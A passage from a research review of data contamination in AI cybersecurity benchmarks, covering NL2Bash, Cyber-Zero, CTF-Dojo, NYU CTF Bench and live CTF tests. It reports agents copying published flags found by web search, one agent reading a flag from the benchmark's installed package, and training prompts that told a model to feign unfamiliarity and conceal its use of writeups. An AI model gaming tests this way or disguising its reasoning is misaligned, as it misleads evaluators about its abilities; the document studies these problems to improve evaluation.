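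Mistakes in the reference answers offer another way to detect memorization. NL2Bash gives two other commands for the same largest-files request, and both are wrong. `find . -type f | sort -nk 5,5 | tail -5` sorts a list of paths by a fifth column that usually doesn't exist, so it tends to return the last five paths in alphabetical order. `du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5` includes folders, so its first result is normally the current folder.

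A single matching mistake is weak evidence of contamination, because file sizes appear in the fifth column of an `ls -l` listing and a model could confuse the two formats without having seen this answer. If a model reproduced many of the 67 invalid commands from InterCode's Bash tasks, coincidence would be unlikely. Even then, the test wouldn't show whether the model had learned the mistakes from the benchmark or from the original web pages.

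### What the indirect evidence supports

No published study appears to have directly measured how much training contamination raises scores on NL2Bash or benchmarks derived from it, or how much scores fall when the requests are reworded. Peters used 162 NL2Bash tasks alongside CyBashBench and three CTF benchmarks, and considered it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in models' training data. That is reasonable given how long NL2Bash has been public, but it doesn't show how much the exposure affected scores.

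That effect depends partly on the scoring method. Westenfelder and colleagues compared several methods on 300 pairs of commands that do the same job in different ways. The NLC2CMD metric recognised only 20% of the pairs as equivalent, and InterCode's method recognised 65%. Running both commands and asking GPT-4 to compare the results raised this to 91%. Remembering the exact reference command therefore helps a model much more under a metric that rejects most correct alternatives than under one that accepts any command that works.

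GPT-4o achieved the best score in the tests, solving 74% of the tasks in InterCode-ALFA. A recited reference command should have passed, so GPT-4o apparently didn't recite one for the 26% of tasks it failed. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation, even though roughly two thirds of the tasks came from NL2Bash. It doesn't show how many of the successes came from memory.

The probabilities that a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned to the reference commands also suggest familiarity with Bash more than memorisation of particular request-command pairs. On average, the first token was about 10,000 times less likely than those that followed. The model could usually continue a command once it had the right utility, but rarely picked that utility unprompted. A model that had memorised the pairs should have given the first token a high probability too. The models tend to put formatting marks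 before a command, which may explain part of the gap.

Extra training on similar pairs did not help much either. Westenfelder and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models on their 40,939 pairs, and six of them then scored lower than the original models when a parser removed extra formatting from the answers. However, the team trained only a small add-on to each model, which is very different from training on the whole web. It had also removed pairs close to the test tasks, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain from seeing the tasks themselves.

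Jacobs and colleagues tested whether documentation helped 22 open models. When they used the reference answers to pick relevant manual pages, the average success rate was 62%, compared with 60% for a simple prompt, which suggests that access to a manual gives little advantage on such short tasks. Giving the models similar examples from NL2Bash lowered the success rate to 37%, probably because more than half of the examples were cut off. The researchers had removed examples that closely matched test tasks, so the experiment did not test the effect of looking up published answers.

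Researchers still use NL2Bash to evaluate recent models. *Think Fast* (2026) includes 131 of its tasks in a study of what frontier models can do without written reasoning. The tasks take people between 30 seconds and 25 minutes, and another language model judges whether each answer is equivalent to the reference. Contamination could matter more in this setting, because a model can recall a long command in one step but may need intermediate reasoning to construct it. If a model remembers the answers to the longer tasks, the study could overestimate how much work it can do without reasoning.

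### How Terminal-Bench limits exposure

*TerminalWorld* (2026) traces the shift in benchmarks from translating single requests to completing multi-step tasks in a live terminal. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 such tasks, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes as hand-crafted and checked by people. An agent may have to compile a program or configure a system, and tests then check whether it succeeded.

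Writing new tasks makes it less likely that a forum post already contains the complete answer. The agent can still use familiar commands, but it has to combine them to reach the required result. *TerminalWorld* warns that benchmark tasks often differ from developers' actual work, so writing new tasks may make a test less realistic.

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution and tests. The agent must not have access to either during a run, or it could copy the solution or write something that passes the tests without completing the task. Both must also stay out of training data, because hiding the tests during a run doesn't help once a model has learned their grading rules. A canary string would offer only partial protection against this.

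### Exposure facts

| Fact | NL2Bash | InterCode's Bash tasks and InterCode-ALFA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Forums, tutorials, blogs and course pages | NL2Bash; InterCode-ALFA adds tasks based on tutorials and books | Hand-crafted tasks |
| Year published | 2018 | 2023 and 2025 | 2025 for Terminal-Bench; 2026 for its paper |
| Full solution public | Yes, in the corpus and often on the original pages | Yes, in the datasets | Each task comes with a reference solution |
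| Answer is a fixed string | No, several commands can be correct | No, scoring compares the effects of commands | No, tests check the result |
| Guards against exposure | No identical request or command in both training and test sets | New file names in InterCode; 917 overlapping rows removed from InterCode-ALFA's training data | Newly written tasks and hidden tests |

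## Models trained on writeups on purpose: Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo

Outsiders could only infer whether GPT-4o had read a picoCTF writeup. Two 2025 projects by the same five authors, Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, leave much less to infer because the researchers themselves trained openly available models on material from past competitions. They then tested the models on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench (NYU-CTF) and Cybench.

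The team tried to keep the test challenges out of the training data in both projects, so neither is a full contamination experiment. The gains mainly reflect what a model learns from solutions to other challenges. CTF-Dojo also compares models' attempts at the same challenges with and without writeups, which comes closer to measuring how much a published solution helps.

### From a writeup to a simulated session

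A competition's servers rarely outlive the event, so an agent often has nothing to practise on, but the writeups stay online. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, started with 6,188 writeups from CTFtime, a website that lists competitions and collects players' solutions. They cover 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions between 2017 and 2025. Two language models then acted out how someone might have solved each challenge:

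1. One model plays the contestant. It considers the challenge's name and description, explains its reasoning and issues one command per turn.
2. The other model plays the Linux terminal. No command actually runs, so this model invents plausible output, which it reconstructs from the writeup.
3. If the contestant gets stuck, the terminal model adds a hint but must not give away the flag.
4. The contestant continues until it submits a flag or gives up.
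5. The team generates up to three sessions per challenge and uses them to fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised collection. The final collection has 9,464 sessions.

The instructions hide where the solution came from. They tell the contestant model to pretend the task is unfamiliar, make mistakes on purpose, take at least ten steps, present hints as its own ideas and never mention a writeup. The published solution shapes the session whether or not the contestant sees the writeup. According to the paper's main text, the contestant doesn't see it, but the printed instructions tell the model to use a writeup "as guidance".

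This could make transcript audits less reliable, because a model trained on such sessions might follow a remembered method while producing false starts and explanations that look like an investigation.

The largest model in the main results, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its average success rate on the three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 33.4%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper gave the gain as 13.1 points, probably because it used a lower starting score, since the CTF-Dojo paper lists the same model at 20.3% before training.

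### Real sessions in CTF-Dojo

CTF-Dojo uses real terminals. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected 658 challenges from an archive run by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. The challenges came from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. A language model wrote the files needed to run each challenge in a container, and 650 passed automatic checks in all three rounds.

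Two models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, tried each challenge up to six times, with 40 turns per attempt. They produced 1,006 successful sessions covering 274 challenges. To stop easy challenges from dominating the training data, the team kept at most two sessions per challenge, which left 486.

| Qwen3-32B | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
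| Before fine-tuning | 60.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 20.3% |
| After CTF-Dojo | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |

CTF-Dojo reports a gain of 11.6 points, but elsewhere gives the starting score as 22.0%, which would make the gain 9.9 points. On Cybench, the number of solved tasks rose only from two to seven.

A session qualified for training if the agent produced the correct flag. Milner and colleagues object that nobody examined how the agent got the flag before the session became training data. A session in which the agent found a flag left in the files by mistake would qualify, and a model trained on it could learn to look for such shortcuts. The CTF-Dojo team did inspect a sample of sessions, but it was looking for text copied from writeups.

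### What a writeup adds during an attempt

The weaker models solved few challenges unaided, so the team gave them published solutions. It collected 8,361 writeups from CTFtime and used approximate matching on competition and task details to pair them with challenges. This matched 252 writeups to 150 challenges, or 23% of the set. The team deleted the flags, two authors checked the results, and the prompt for each matched challenge included one randomly chosen writeup.

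The paper reports that writeups raised success rates by up to 64% in relative terms. That figure is for Qwen3-14B, the weakest of the six models tested, which rose from 12.9% to 21.1%.

| Model | Without writeups | With writeups | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 12% |
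| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 64% |

In percentage points, the strongest model gained the most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose by 10.2 points and Qwen3-14B by 8.2.

All these figures understate the effect on challenges that had a writeup, because they also include the 508 that did not. On average, the models solved 217 challenges when writeups were available and 168 when they were not. If all 49 extra successes were among the 150 challenges that had a writeup, the success rate on those challenges rose by about 33 percentage points.

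If the score increase of 0.074 equals *e*(1 − *p*)*m*, with *e* at 0.23 and *p* at 0.26, then *m* is about 0.44. This means writeups turned roughly 44% of the failures on challenges that had one into successes. The estimate assumes that the matched challenges were as hard as the others and that scores on the unmatched ones did not change by chance. Separate results for the 150 matched challenges would have made both assumptions unnecessary.

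The estimate applies more directly to test-time lookup than to training contamination, because the models could read the solution, without the flag, while they worked. A model that saw the same page once during training might remember little of it.

The team removed the writeups from the sessions before training on them. Two authors then checked a 20% sample for reasoning that copied or paraphrased the writeups. Zhuo and colleagues say this helps confirm that the data reflect "genuinely self-directed problem-solving". That claim is hard to reconcile with their prompt, which told the model to use the writeup's strategies without referring to it. The commands that the writeup suggested remain in the session after its text is deleted.

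### How the team removed test challenges

Cyber-Zero excluded writeups from the competitions that supply the benchmarks' tasks. This is safer than comparing text, because it also removes writeups that describe a challenge in completely different words. However, it relies on each writeup naming the correct competition.

CTF-Dojo filtered individual challenges, and the team removed three by hand because they appeared in the benchmarks. The team used approximate matching only to find writeups for training challenges, and the paper describes no similar comparison between training and test material.

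The paper's challenge list still includes solved tasks from competitions that the benchmarks use. Six are from CSAW 2017 and three are from the 2021 CSAW qualifiers. NYU CTF Bench draws on CSAW competitions from 2017 to 2023. Another three tasks are from HKCert 2022, and HKCert is one of Cybench's sources.

These twelve challenges are not necessarily test tasks, since a benchmark may use only part of a competition, and the team must have made some comparison to find the three it removed. But the 32B model gained only about 11 tasks on NYU CTF Bench, so if the nine CSAW challenges were repeated there, they could explain most of the gain.

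Both filters can miss reused challenges. Suppose another competition renames Locked Diary to Secret Journal and changes the number 42 to 57. A writeup for Secret Journal would pass a filter based on the original name or competition, but it would contain the entire method. The same could happen if a practice site reposted the old program under a new title. Filtering by competition also misses a trick that a challenge author reuses at several events.

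Matching names can also mislead. CTF-Dojo contains challenges called `babyrsa` from both 0CTF 2019 and DownUnderCTF 2020, and the name alone doesn't show whether they are related.

Even a perfect filter would affect only the new training data. Qwen3 may already have learned test solutions from the web during its original training, and fine-tuning could make it better at using them. Measuring improvement against the model's score before fine-tuning excludes successes it could already achieve, but not any gain from using those learned solutions better.

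### Skill, familiarity or overlap

Some of the gain probably comes from learning the test software. Both projects used commands from EnIGMA, the agent system that the team also used as the basis for its tests. The fine-tuned models had therefore been trained to open files, examine programs and submit flags in the required format. Palisade's tests of GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF had already shown how much the interface can affect results.

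Practice with similar commands is not enough by itself. Zhuo and colleagues also tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to fix software using SWE-agent, which supplies part of EnIGMA's command set. It did worse on all three benchmarks than their baseline, the general model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This suggests that the security content of Cyber-Zero's sessions mattered, but it doesn't show whether the models trained on them learned general methods or solutions to particular challenges.

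The scaling experiments have the same limitation. Increasing the share of training challenges from 10% to 100% raised the 14B model's InterCode-CTF score from 58.2% to 73.6%, compared with 60.4% before fine-tuning. More challenges could teach broader skills, but they also make it more likely that one closely resembles a test task. Using three sessions per challenge instead of one raised the same model's NYU CTF Bench score from 5.7% to 9.9%, but repetition can strengthen either a useful habit or the memory of a particular solution.

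Comparing the two datasets gives some evidence that the models learned general skills. Cyber-Zero used almost twenty times as many sessions as CTF-Dojo, yet its 32B model scored only 1.5 points higher. If the gains came mainly from accidental matches with test tasks, the much larger dataset should have had a bigger advantage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because CTF-Dojo used real sessions and a looser filter.

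More than half of the extra tasks that CTF-Dojo's 32B model solved were in InterCode-CTF, whose challenges come from picoCTF. CTF-Dojo lists all 17 of its own picoCTF challenges as unsolved, so they produced no training sessions. Direct overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gain, although challenges from other competitions may have used the same simple tricks.

The main text of the Cyber-Zero paper claims that its models learned to reason instead of memorising, but reports no experiment that separates the two. The CTF-Dojo paper doesn't report one either. A direct test would divide the benchmark tasks into two random halves and fine-tune two copies of a model, each on writeups for a different half. If each copy did better on the half covered by its training writeups, the difference would estimate the effect of exposure. Differences in difficulty between the halves would largely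 cancel out, because each half would be exposed for one copy and unexposed for the other.

### Old competitions as training data

These projects give developers a good reason to collect old solutions. Deliberately training on those solutions can contaminate a new benchmark, even if the developer excludes every existing one. Cyber-Zero's filter covers three existing benchmarks. If someone later builds another from the remaining competitions, models that used this data will already have been trained on many of the solutions.

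New challenges may soon enter training data too. CTF-Dojo's software prepares a container in about half a second, and the team plans to convert new challenges as pwn.college adds them. Zhuo and colleagues propose testing models on active competitions instead, as *CTFusion* does.

Developers trained models on writeups before Cyber-Zero. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cipher, a 2024 model, was trained on 300 writeups from Hack The Box, which also supplies tasks for Cybench. The survey covers 81 papers and describes a more recent move from imitating solutions to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a task repeatedly and is rewarded when a program confirms success, for example by checking the flag.

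Pentest-R1, from 2025, uses this method on CTF challenges. Pen-Strategist, from 2026, applies the same training algorithm to planning attacks and reports that task completion improved by 47.5% on average. Penetron is another 2026 system in this category.

Filtering writeups doesn't prevent exposure through reinforcement learning, because a model that practises on a challenge until it succeeds can learn the solution without reading about it. Developers therefore also need to remove test challenges from practice environments. He et al. note that CTF platforms are now used for both testing and training, and that pass-or-fail scores can't distinguish real ability from adaptation to a benchmark.

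### Exposure facts

| Fact | Cyber-Zero | CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | CTFtime writeups for 4,610 challenges | 658 challenges from the pwn.college archive |
| Year published | 2025, using competitions from 2017 to 2025 | 2025, using competitions from 2011 to 2025 |
| Full solution public | Yes, every challenge has a writeup | The team matched writeups to 150 challenges; others may exist |
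| Answer is a fixed string | Usually, as in most CTFs | For some challenges; others generate a new flag for each run |
| Guards against exposure | Excluded competitions used by the three benchmarks | Removed three test challenges by hand; deleted flags from hints and writeups from training sessions |

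## NYU CTF Bench compared with live competitions

Filters like those in CTF-Dojo only help if a model's developer uses them. An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can test agents on challenges before anyone has published a solution. In 2025, researchers at KAIST ran agents in five live competitions and compared the results with NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of old competition challenges. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges but only 6.3% of the live ones. *CTFusion*, their 2026 paper, treats the gap as a sign that old benchmarks overstate ability, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

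### University challenges published with their flags

The old challenges come from CSAW, New York University's (NYU) annual security event. More than 3,000 students and professionals enter its preliminary round, and over 100 teams reach the final. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues started with 568 CSAW challenges and checked by hand which ones still worked. The benchmark they released in 2024 has 200 challenges from 2017 to 2023. Of these, 125 come from preliminary rounds and 75 from finals. Just over half are in cryptography (52) or reverse engineering (51). The rest cover exploiting compiled programs (39), miscellaneous tasks (24), web attacks (19) and forensics (15).

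Each challenge has a data file containing its name, its description, a list of the files a contestant would have received, and the real flag. The test software hides the flag from the model, but Shao and colleagues published the whole collection, including these data files and the original source code. A model could have learned a method from a contestant's writeup or a flag from the benchmark itself.

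The dates make this plausible for all three models that the KAIST team tested, because every CSAW challenge in the set is older than the models' knowledge cutoffs. The developers give those cutoffs as April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and early 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benchmark came out close to the first two dates, so for those two models the older writeups are a more likely source than the benchmark's own files.

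### Six agents behind one team account

In a CTF, each account normally represents one team. If every agent had its own account, the extra entrants would fill up the scoreboard and push human teams down the rankings. Sharing one account avoids this, but once one agent solves a challenge, the site marks it as solved for the whole team, so the other agents can no longer attempt it from scratch.

CTFusion solves both problems by placing a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agents and the competition site:

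1. Each agent requests the challenges and downloads their files through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.
2. The agent works in its own container, so it can't see what the others are doing.
3. When it has a possible flag, it submits it to the proxy.
4. If no agent has solved the challenge yet, the proxy sends the flag to the competition site. A correct flag earns the team its points.
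5. If another agent has already solved it, the proxy checks the new submission against the known flag without contacting the site.
6. The proxy reports the result only to the agent that submitted the flag. The other agents still see the challenge as unsolved.

The competition site therefore receives at most one correct flag per challenge, however many agents find it. Wrong guesses before the first solve presumably also reach the site, because the proxy has no known flag to check them against. The agents still add one team to the human competitors' scoreboard.

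The software works with CTFd, an open-source platform for hosting competitions. The KAIST team found CTFd in use at 45 of 192 online competitions held between January and August 2025. The team chose five that allowed automated access and covered a range of categories: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. All five took place in July or August 2025, after the three models' cutoffs.

### Scores on old and live challenges

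The team ran each model with two agent systems: EnIGMA, which Zhuo and colleagues also used, and D-CIPHER, which divides the work between a planner and several executors. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with about $3 of model use per attempt, and the challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The old set had 180 challenges. The paper starts from 210, removes four used during development and reports problems with another 26. It describes repairing some of these, but the total is 180 only if all 26 were left out. The percentages for the live competitions correspond to a total of 176 challenges. The table gives the published rates and the number of solved challenges each implies.

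| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench (180 challenges) | Live competitions (176 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% (35) | 9.7% (17) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% (26) | 5.1% (9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% (22) | 5.1% (9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% (19) | 5.1% (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% (31) | 6.8% (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% (23) | 5.7% (10) |
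| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Every combination did at least twice as well on the old challenges, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. For GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, the gap is 9.8 points, with an approximate 95% interval from 2.5 to 17.0. Four of the other five intervals also exclude zero, and the one for Claude with D-CIPHER only just includes it. All six combinations attempted the same challenges, so their results aren't independent.

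GPT-4.1 ranked first, Gemini second and Claude third on both sets. This is weak evidence that exposure leaves rankings unchanged, because three models can be ranked in only six ways and two rankings will sometimes match by chance. GPT-4.1's live lead over Gemini was also small, at 26 successes to 22 across both agents, and with D-CIPHER alone Gemini was ahead by one.

Many failures had little to do with security knowledge. Of the failed attempts on NYU CTF Bench, 45% reached the spending limit and 30% stalled, for example because a program waited forever for input. In another 24%, the agent gave up. A tight budget may make memorized methods more valuable, because recalling a method costs less than working it out.

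### Why competition weights don't settle the question of difficulty

The KAIST team compared difficulty using the weights that CTFtime assigns to each event. CTFtime bases these weights on participation, results and community votes, and uses them to convert a team's placing into rating points. The average weight was 31.6 for the CSAW events and 39.6 for the live ones. *CTFusion* concludes that the two groups were broadly comparable, with the live events somewhat harder.

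The averages do not show how widely the weights vary. UIUCTF has a weight of 69.35 and SekaiCTF 55, while the other three live competitions are between 24 and 25. The medians are almost identical, at 24.7 for the live competitions and 24.8 for CSAW.

A weight also describes a whole event, but the experiment compares individual challenges. NYU CTF Bench contains only the CSAW challenges that Shao and colleagues could still run, which may be easier or harder than the ones left out. The weights don't account for the mix of categories either. On the old set, the agents solved about 27% of miscellaneous challenges but only 5% of forensics challenges, so a live event with more forensics would have produced lower scores even if no model had seen any solutions.

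The results at the two heaviest events show how poorly the weights can predict an agent's performance. At UIUCTF, all six combinations ranked among the 642 teams that solved at least one challenge. SekaiCTF has a lower weight, but five of the six combinations were unranked there, presumably because they solved nothing. SekaiCTF does not explain the whole gap. If those five did score zero, leaving out its 37 challenges would raise the live average to 7.8% at most.

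The share of human teams that solved each challenge would be a better measure of difficulty, since evaluators could use it to match individual old and new tasks. It would still be imperfect, because *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) found that some challenges that were hard for people were manageable for agents, and vice versa. A difference-in-differences comparison would avoid rating difficulty, but it requires a capable model trained before the CSAW solutions appeared.

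The KAIST team says it can't separate difficulty from contamination and calls its analysis suggestive. The main comparison supports the narrower conclusion that scores on NYU CTF Bench poorly predicted how often these agents would solve challenges in a current competition.

### Telling the model not to use what it knows

In a second experiment, the team kept the old challenges and changed only the prompt. They told D-CIPHER, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and asked it to rely on its own reasoning. The experiment covered only GPT-4.1 and Gemini because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available.

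GPT-4.1 solved 26 of the 180 challenges without the instruction and 17 with it. Gemini solved 23 without it and 18 with it. The combined solve rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. *CTFusion* concludes that recalling or reconstructing known solutions probably accounted for a significant portion of D-CIPHER's successes.

A simple test treats the two conditions as separate groups of 360 results. The combined success rate is 84/720, or 0.117, which gives

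SE = √[0.117 × 0.883 × (1/360 + 1/360)] ≈ 0.024,

*z* = (0.136 − 0.097) / 0.024 ≈ 1.6.

If the instruction had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.8 to 8.6 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

The two conditions used the same challenges, however, so a paired test would be more sensitive. If the models lost 14 successes and gained none, the standard error would be 1.0 point and *z* would be 3.8. If they lost 40 and gained 26, the net drop would still be 14, but *z* would be 1.7. The paper gives only totals, which fit either case.

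Even a clear drop would be hard to interpret, because a prompt can't delete what a model has learned. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) faced the same problem in *BioStudyBench*, which tests whether agents can reproduce biomedical findings. They cite one study in which models told to act as if they had an earlier cutoff still used later knowledge, and another in which similar instructions failed to stop models recalling memorised values. They therefore chose papers published after the models' stated cutoffs instead of asking the models to ignore older ones.

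The instruction could also make an agent worse at solving challenges honestly. The KAIST team meant to allow normal security knowledge, but the wording forbids all pre-trained knowledge, which in Locked Diary would include the fact that applying XOR twice restores the original text. A model that took the instruction literally might avoid standard techniques or give up earlier.

The experiment could therefore understate the effect of memory, because recall continued, or overstate it, because the prompt weakened the agent. The researchers could have measured the harm done by the prompt by giving the same instruction in a live competition, where the challenges are new and the models can't have memorised solutions. They could then have subtracted the drop in the live competition from the drop on the old set.

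### Adding web search

A third experiment tested lookup by giving D-CIPHER a search tool and requiring every plan to begin with a web search. Averaged over the three models, success on the old challenges rose from 12.59% (68 of 540) to 24.07% (130 of 540).

The logs contained 71 cases in which an agent looked up a solution. In 63 it copied the flag, and in the other eight it followed a writeup. The agents found these answers on CTFtime, contestants' blogs and public code repositories. In one case, an agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag stored inside.

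Contestants routinely search for techniques, and the KAIST team objects to a search only when the agent relies on a published solution to the challenge it is attempting. In one run, the search returned general guides to exploiting compiled programs, and the agent then found the program's flaw on its own. The version of the agent without search also solved that challenge.

The 71 lookups outnumber the 62 extra successes. If each lookup produced a separate success, removing those successes would leave 59 of 540, a solve rate of 10.9%, slightly lower than the score without search. The paper describes the 71 cases as attempts, so some may have failed or involved the same challenge, and the agents might have solved some of those challenges without help. Still, the figures are consistent with lookup accounting for the entire improvement.

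The experiment shows that allowing web access on a public benchmark can nearly double an agent's score without making the agent any better at hacking. It doesn't explain how the original agents reached 14.4%, because they had no search tool. It also doesn't show how often agents would look up answers by choice, since the prompt required them to search.

A live competition lets agents use the web as human contestants do, with much less risk that they will find the answer. The KAIST team reports no live results for the search version. Such results would have shown how much ordinary research helps when no solution is online.

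### AI-assisted teams at NeuroGrid

Other live events produced much higher scores, usually with people involved. In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with separate tracks for people and AI agents. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32 and the best human team solved all 36.

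The best result among 120 teams is not comparable with CTFusion's average over six fixed combinations. Among NeuroGrid teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams had an average success rate of 27%, compared with 16% for human teams. Both groups were self-selected, so the difference doesn't measure what AI would add to a typical team.

Hack The Box describes the AI teams as having "human-in-the-loop oversight", which can mean anything from starting a program to choosing the next step of an attack. Two entrants described their methods in more detail. One of them, Alias Robotics, won with 41 of the 45 flags (some challenges had more than one). *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), the company's account of its own product, describes the system as autonomous but also says that people can steer it during a competition. It doesn't break down the 41 flags by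 how much help the system received.

The other entrant, 0ca, finished fifth with 38 flags, and *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) lists the tools used for each challenge. Automated runs of 0ca's own agent solved 18 challenges. A person and a coding assistant working together solved another five, in what 0ca calls a more interactive approach. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, solved seven more, with 0ca encouraging them to try something new when they gave up. 0ca says that none of the challenges were solved manually, but a person still contributed by deciding when an agent should continue and which model should try next.

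Tang and colleagues' study better indicates how much this kind of help can improve an agent's score. They held a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges and ran autonomous agents on the same set. The best agent failed five challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. With occasional guidance from its developers, it then solved two of those five, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place.

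Human help accounted for two of the agent's 14 solved challenges. On one of them, the agent had spent its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person told it to analyse the code instead, supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked and suggested that it inspect more of the program. The agent then completed the challenge itself. These results come from one agent on 17 challenges, so they can't establish what proportion of solves depended on human help at NeuroGrid. The developers also already knew which challenges the agent had failed to solve when they gave their hints.

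Because humans helped, a team's whole score can't be attributed to its agent, but it still has some value as evidence because nobody on the team had a published solution to copy. NeuroGrid shows that some AI-assisted teams could solve most of a new set of challenges, which CTFusion's live scores would not have suggested. Tang and colleagues' results are more directly relevant because their best agent solved 12 of 17 new challenges without help. Their results don't contradict CTFusion's, since they used newer models, a different agent and different challenges.

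### Live results from 2026

Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark was a competition for company security teams, some of which registered accounts for AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 such accounts across 54 teams, of which 46 were active. Agents produced 4.2% of the submitted flags and 4.6% of the points. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, but strong teams may have been more likely to adopt agents, and the company doesn't claim that the agents caused their success.

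Fifteen teams completed every challenge in 2026, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the challenges, competitors, preparation and tools all changed over that period, and the data can't separate their effects. The published figures also don't give a success rate for agents working alone. The event is therefore better evidence of how teams used AI than of what an agent could solve.

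Results from BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, are more informative about recent models. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), written by a contestant from a security-testing firm, reports that 16 teams solved every challenge in the 2026 competition, whereas only the winning team had come close in 2025. The top ten teams in 2026 had fully automated the solving process, and many challenges were solved within minutes of release.

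The contestant gave Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, a one-line request to solve each challenge and occasionally stepped in. According to the post, Claude Code and Codex could solve all but a few challenges that involved searching public information about people or places. The post is one participant's account of a competition with easy to medium challenges, not a controlled test. But the challenges were new, so remembered or looked-up solutions can't easily explain why so many teams finished.

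AI has been less successful at harder competitions. Include Security says that AI still can't solve most challenges on its own at hxp or the hacking conference DEF CON, although agents could apparently handle hxp's cryptography challenges by December 2025. Its DEF CON example is from August 2025, before the release of Opus 4.6 and later models, so it may no longer reflect what agents can do.

Given these results, CTFusion's 6.3% is a poor estimate of current ability. Newer models may not show the same doubling of scores on old challenges either. If the two sets had been equally hard, the formula *e*(1 − *p*)*m* would give a value of about 0.09 for *em*. With the same *em*, a model that solved 90% of challenges unaided would gain less than one point from exposure. But a stronger model might recall more, which would make *m* larger.

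Recent models score much higher on older public challenges. Milner and colleagues ran six 2026 models with D-CIPHER and the same $3 limit on CTFTiny, a smaller benchmark from the NYU group. The median model recovered 86% of the flags. Only 8.6% of recoveries lacked evidence of an attack or a sound derivation, the lowest share of the four benchmarks in the audit. This is evidence against widespread copying of flags, but it doesn't show whether the models remembered methods.

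### How long a live challenge stays clean

Models can't have trained on solutions to a live competition's own challenges, but they may have trained on solutions to similar ones. The firm Include Security notes that easier challenges are often minor variations on earlier ones. Experienced players told the firm that attacks on symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, remain harder for AI partly because fewer writeups exist. If they are right, models still benefit from old writeups in a new competition, as human contestants do.

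New tasks can also be easier to answer from general knowledge than they appear. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after the model's training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it correctly predicted the direction and significance of 83% of those that showed an effect. A CTF flag is much harder to predict than a yes-or-no result, but an agent may still guess the right method from the type of challenge.

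Challenges from live competitions soon become a contamination risk. The organisers of BSidesSF publish source code and writeups after the event, and 0ca has posted full transcripts of the NeuroGrid attempts. An evaluator who runs a later model on the same challenges can no longer assume that it hasn't trained on the solutions. Testing the later model on a different competition makes its score hard to compare with an earlier model's, because the competitions may differ in difficulty.

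The time limit also prevented the KAIST team from running each combination often enough during the events to estimate how much its results would vary. Entering several models in the same event makes them easier to compare, because they all attempt the same new challenges, but five competitions chosen for their software and access rules are still a small sample. *CTFusion* recommends prioritizing live tests and keeping fixed benchmarks as secondary evidence.

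### Exposure facts

| Fact | NYU CTF Bench | CTFusion's live competitions | NeuroGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | CSAW competitions from 2017 to 2023 | Five online competitions | Hack The Box |
| Year published | 2024 for the benchmark | July and August 2025; paper in 2026 | November 2025 |
| Full solution public | Yes, for many challenges; the benchmark's files also contain the flags | Not at the time of the test | Not during the event; 0ca later published transcripts |
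| Answer is a fixed string | Yes | Yes, a flag | Yes, one or more flags per challenge |
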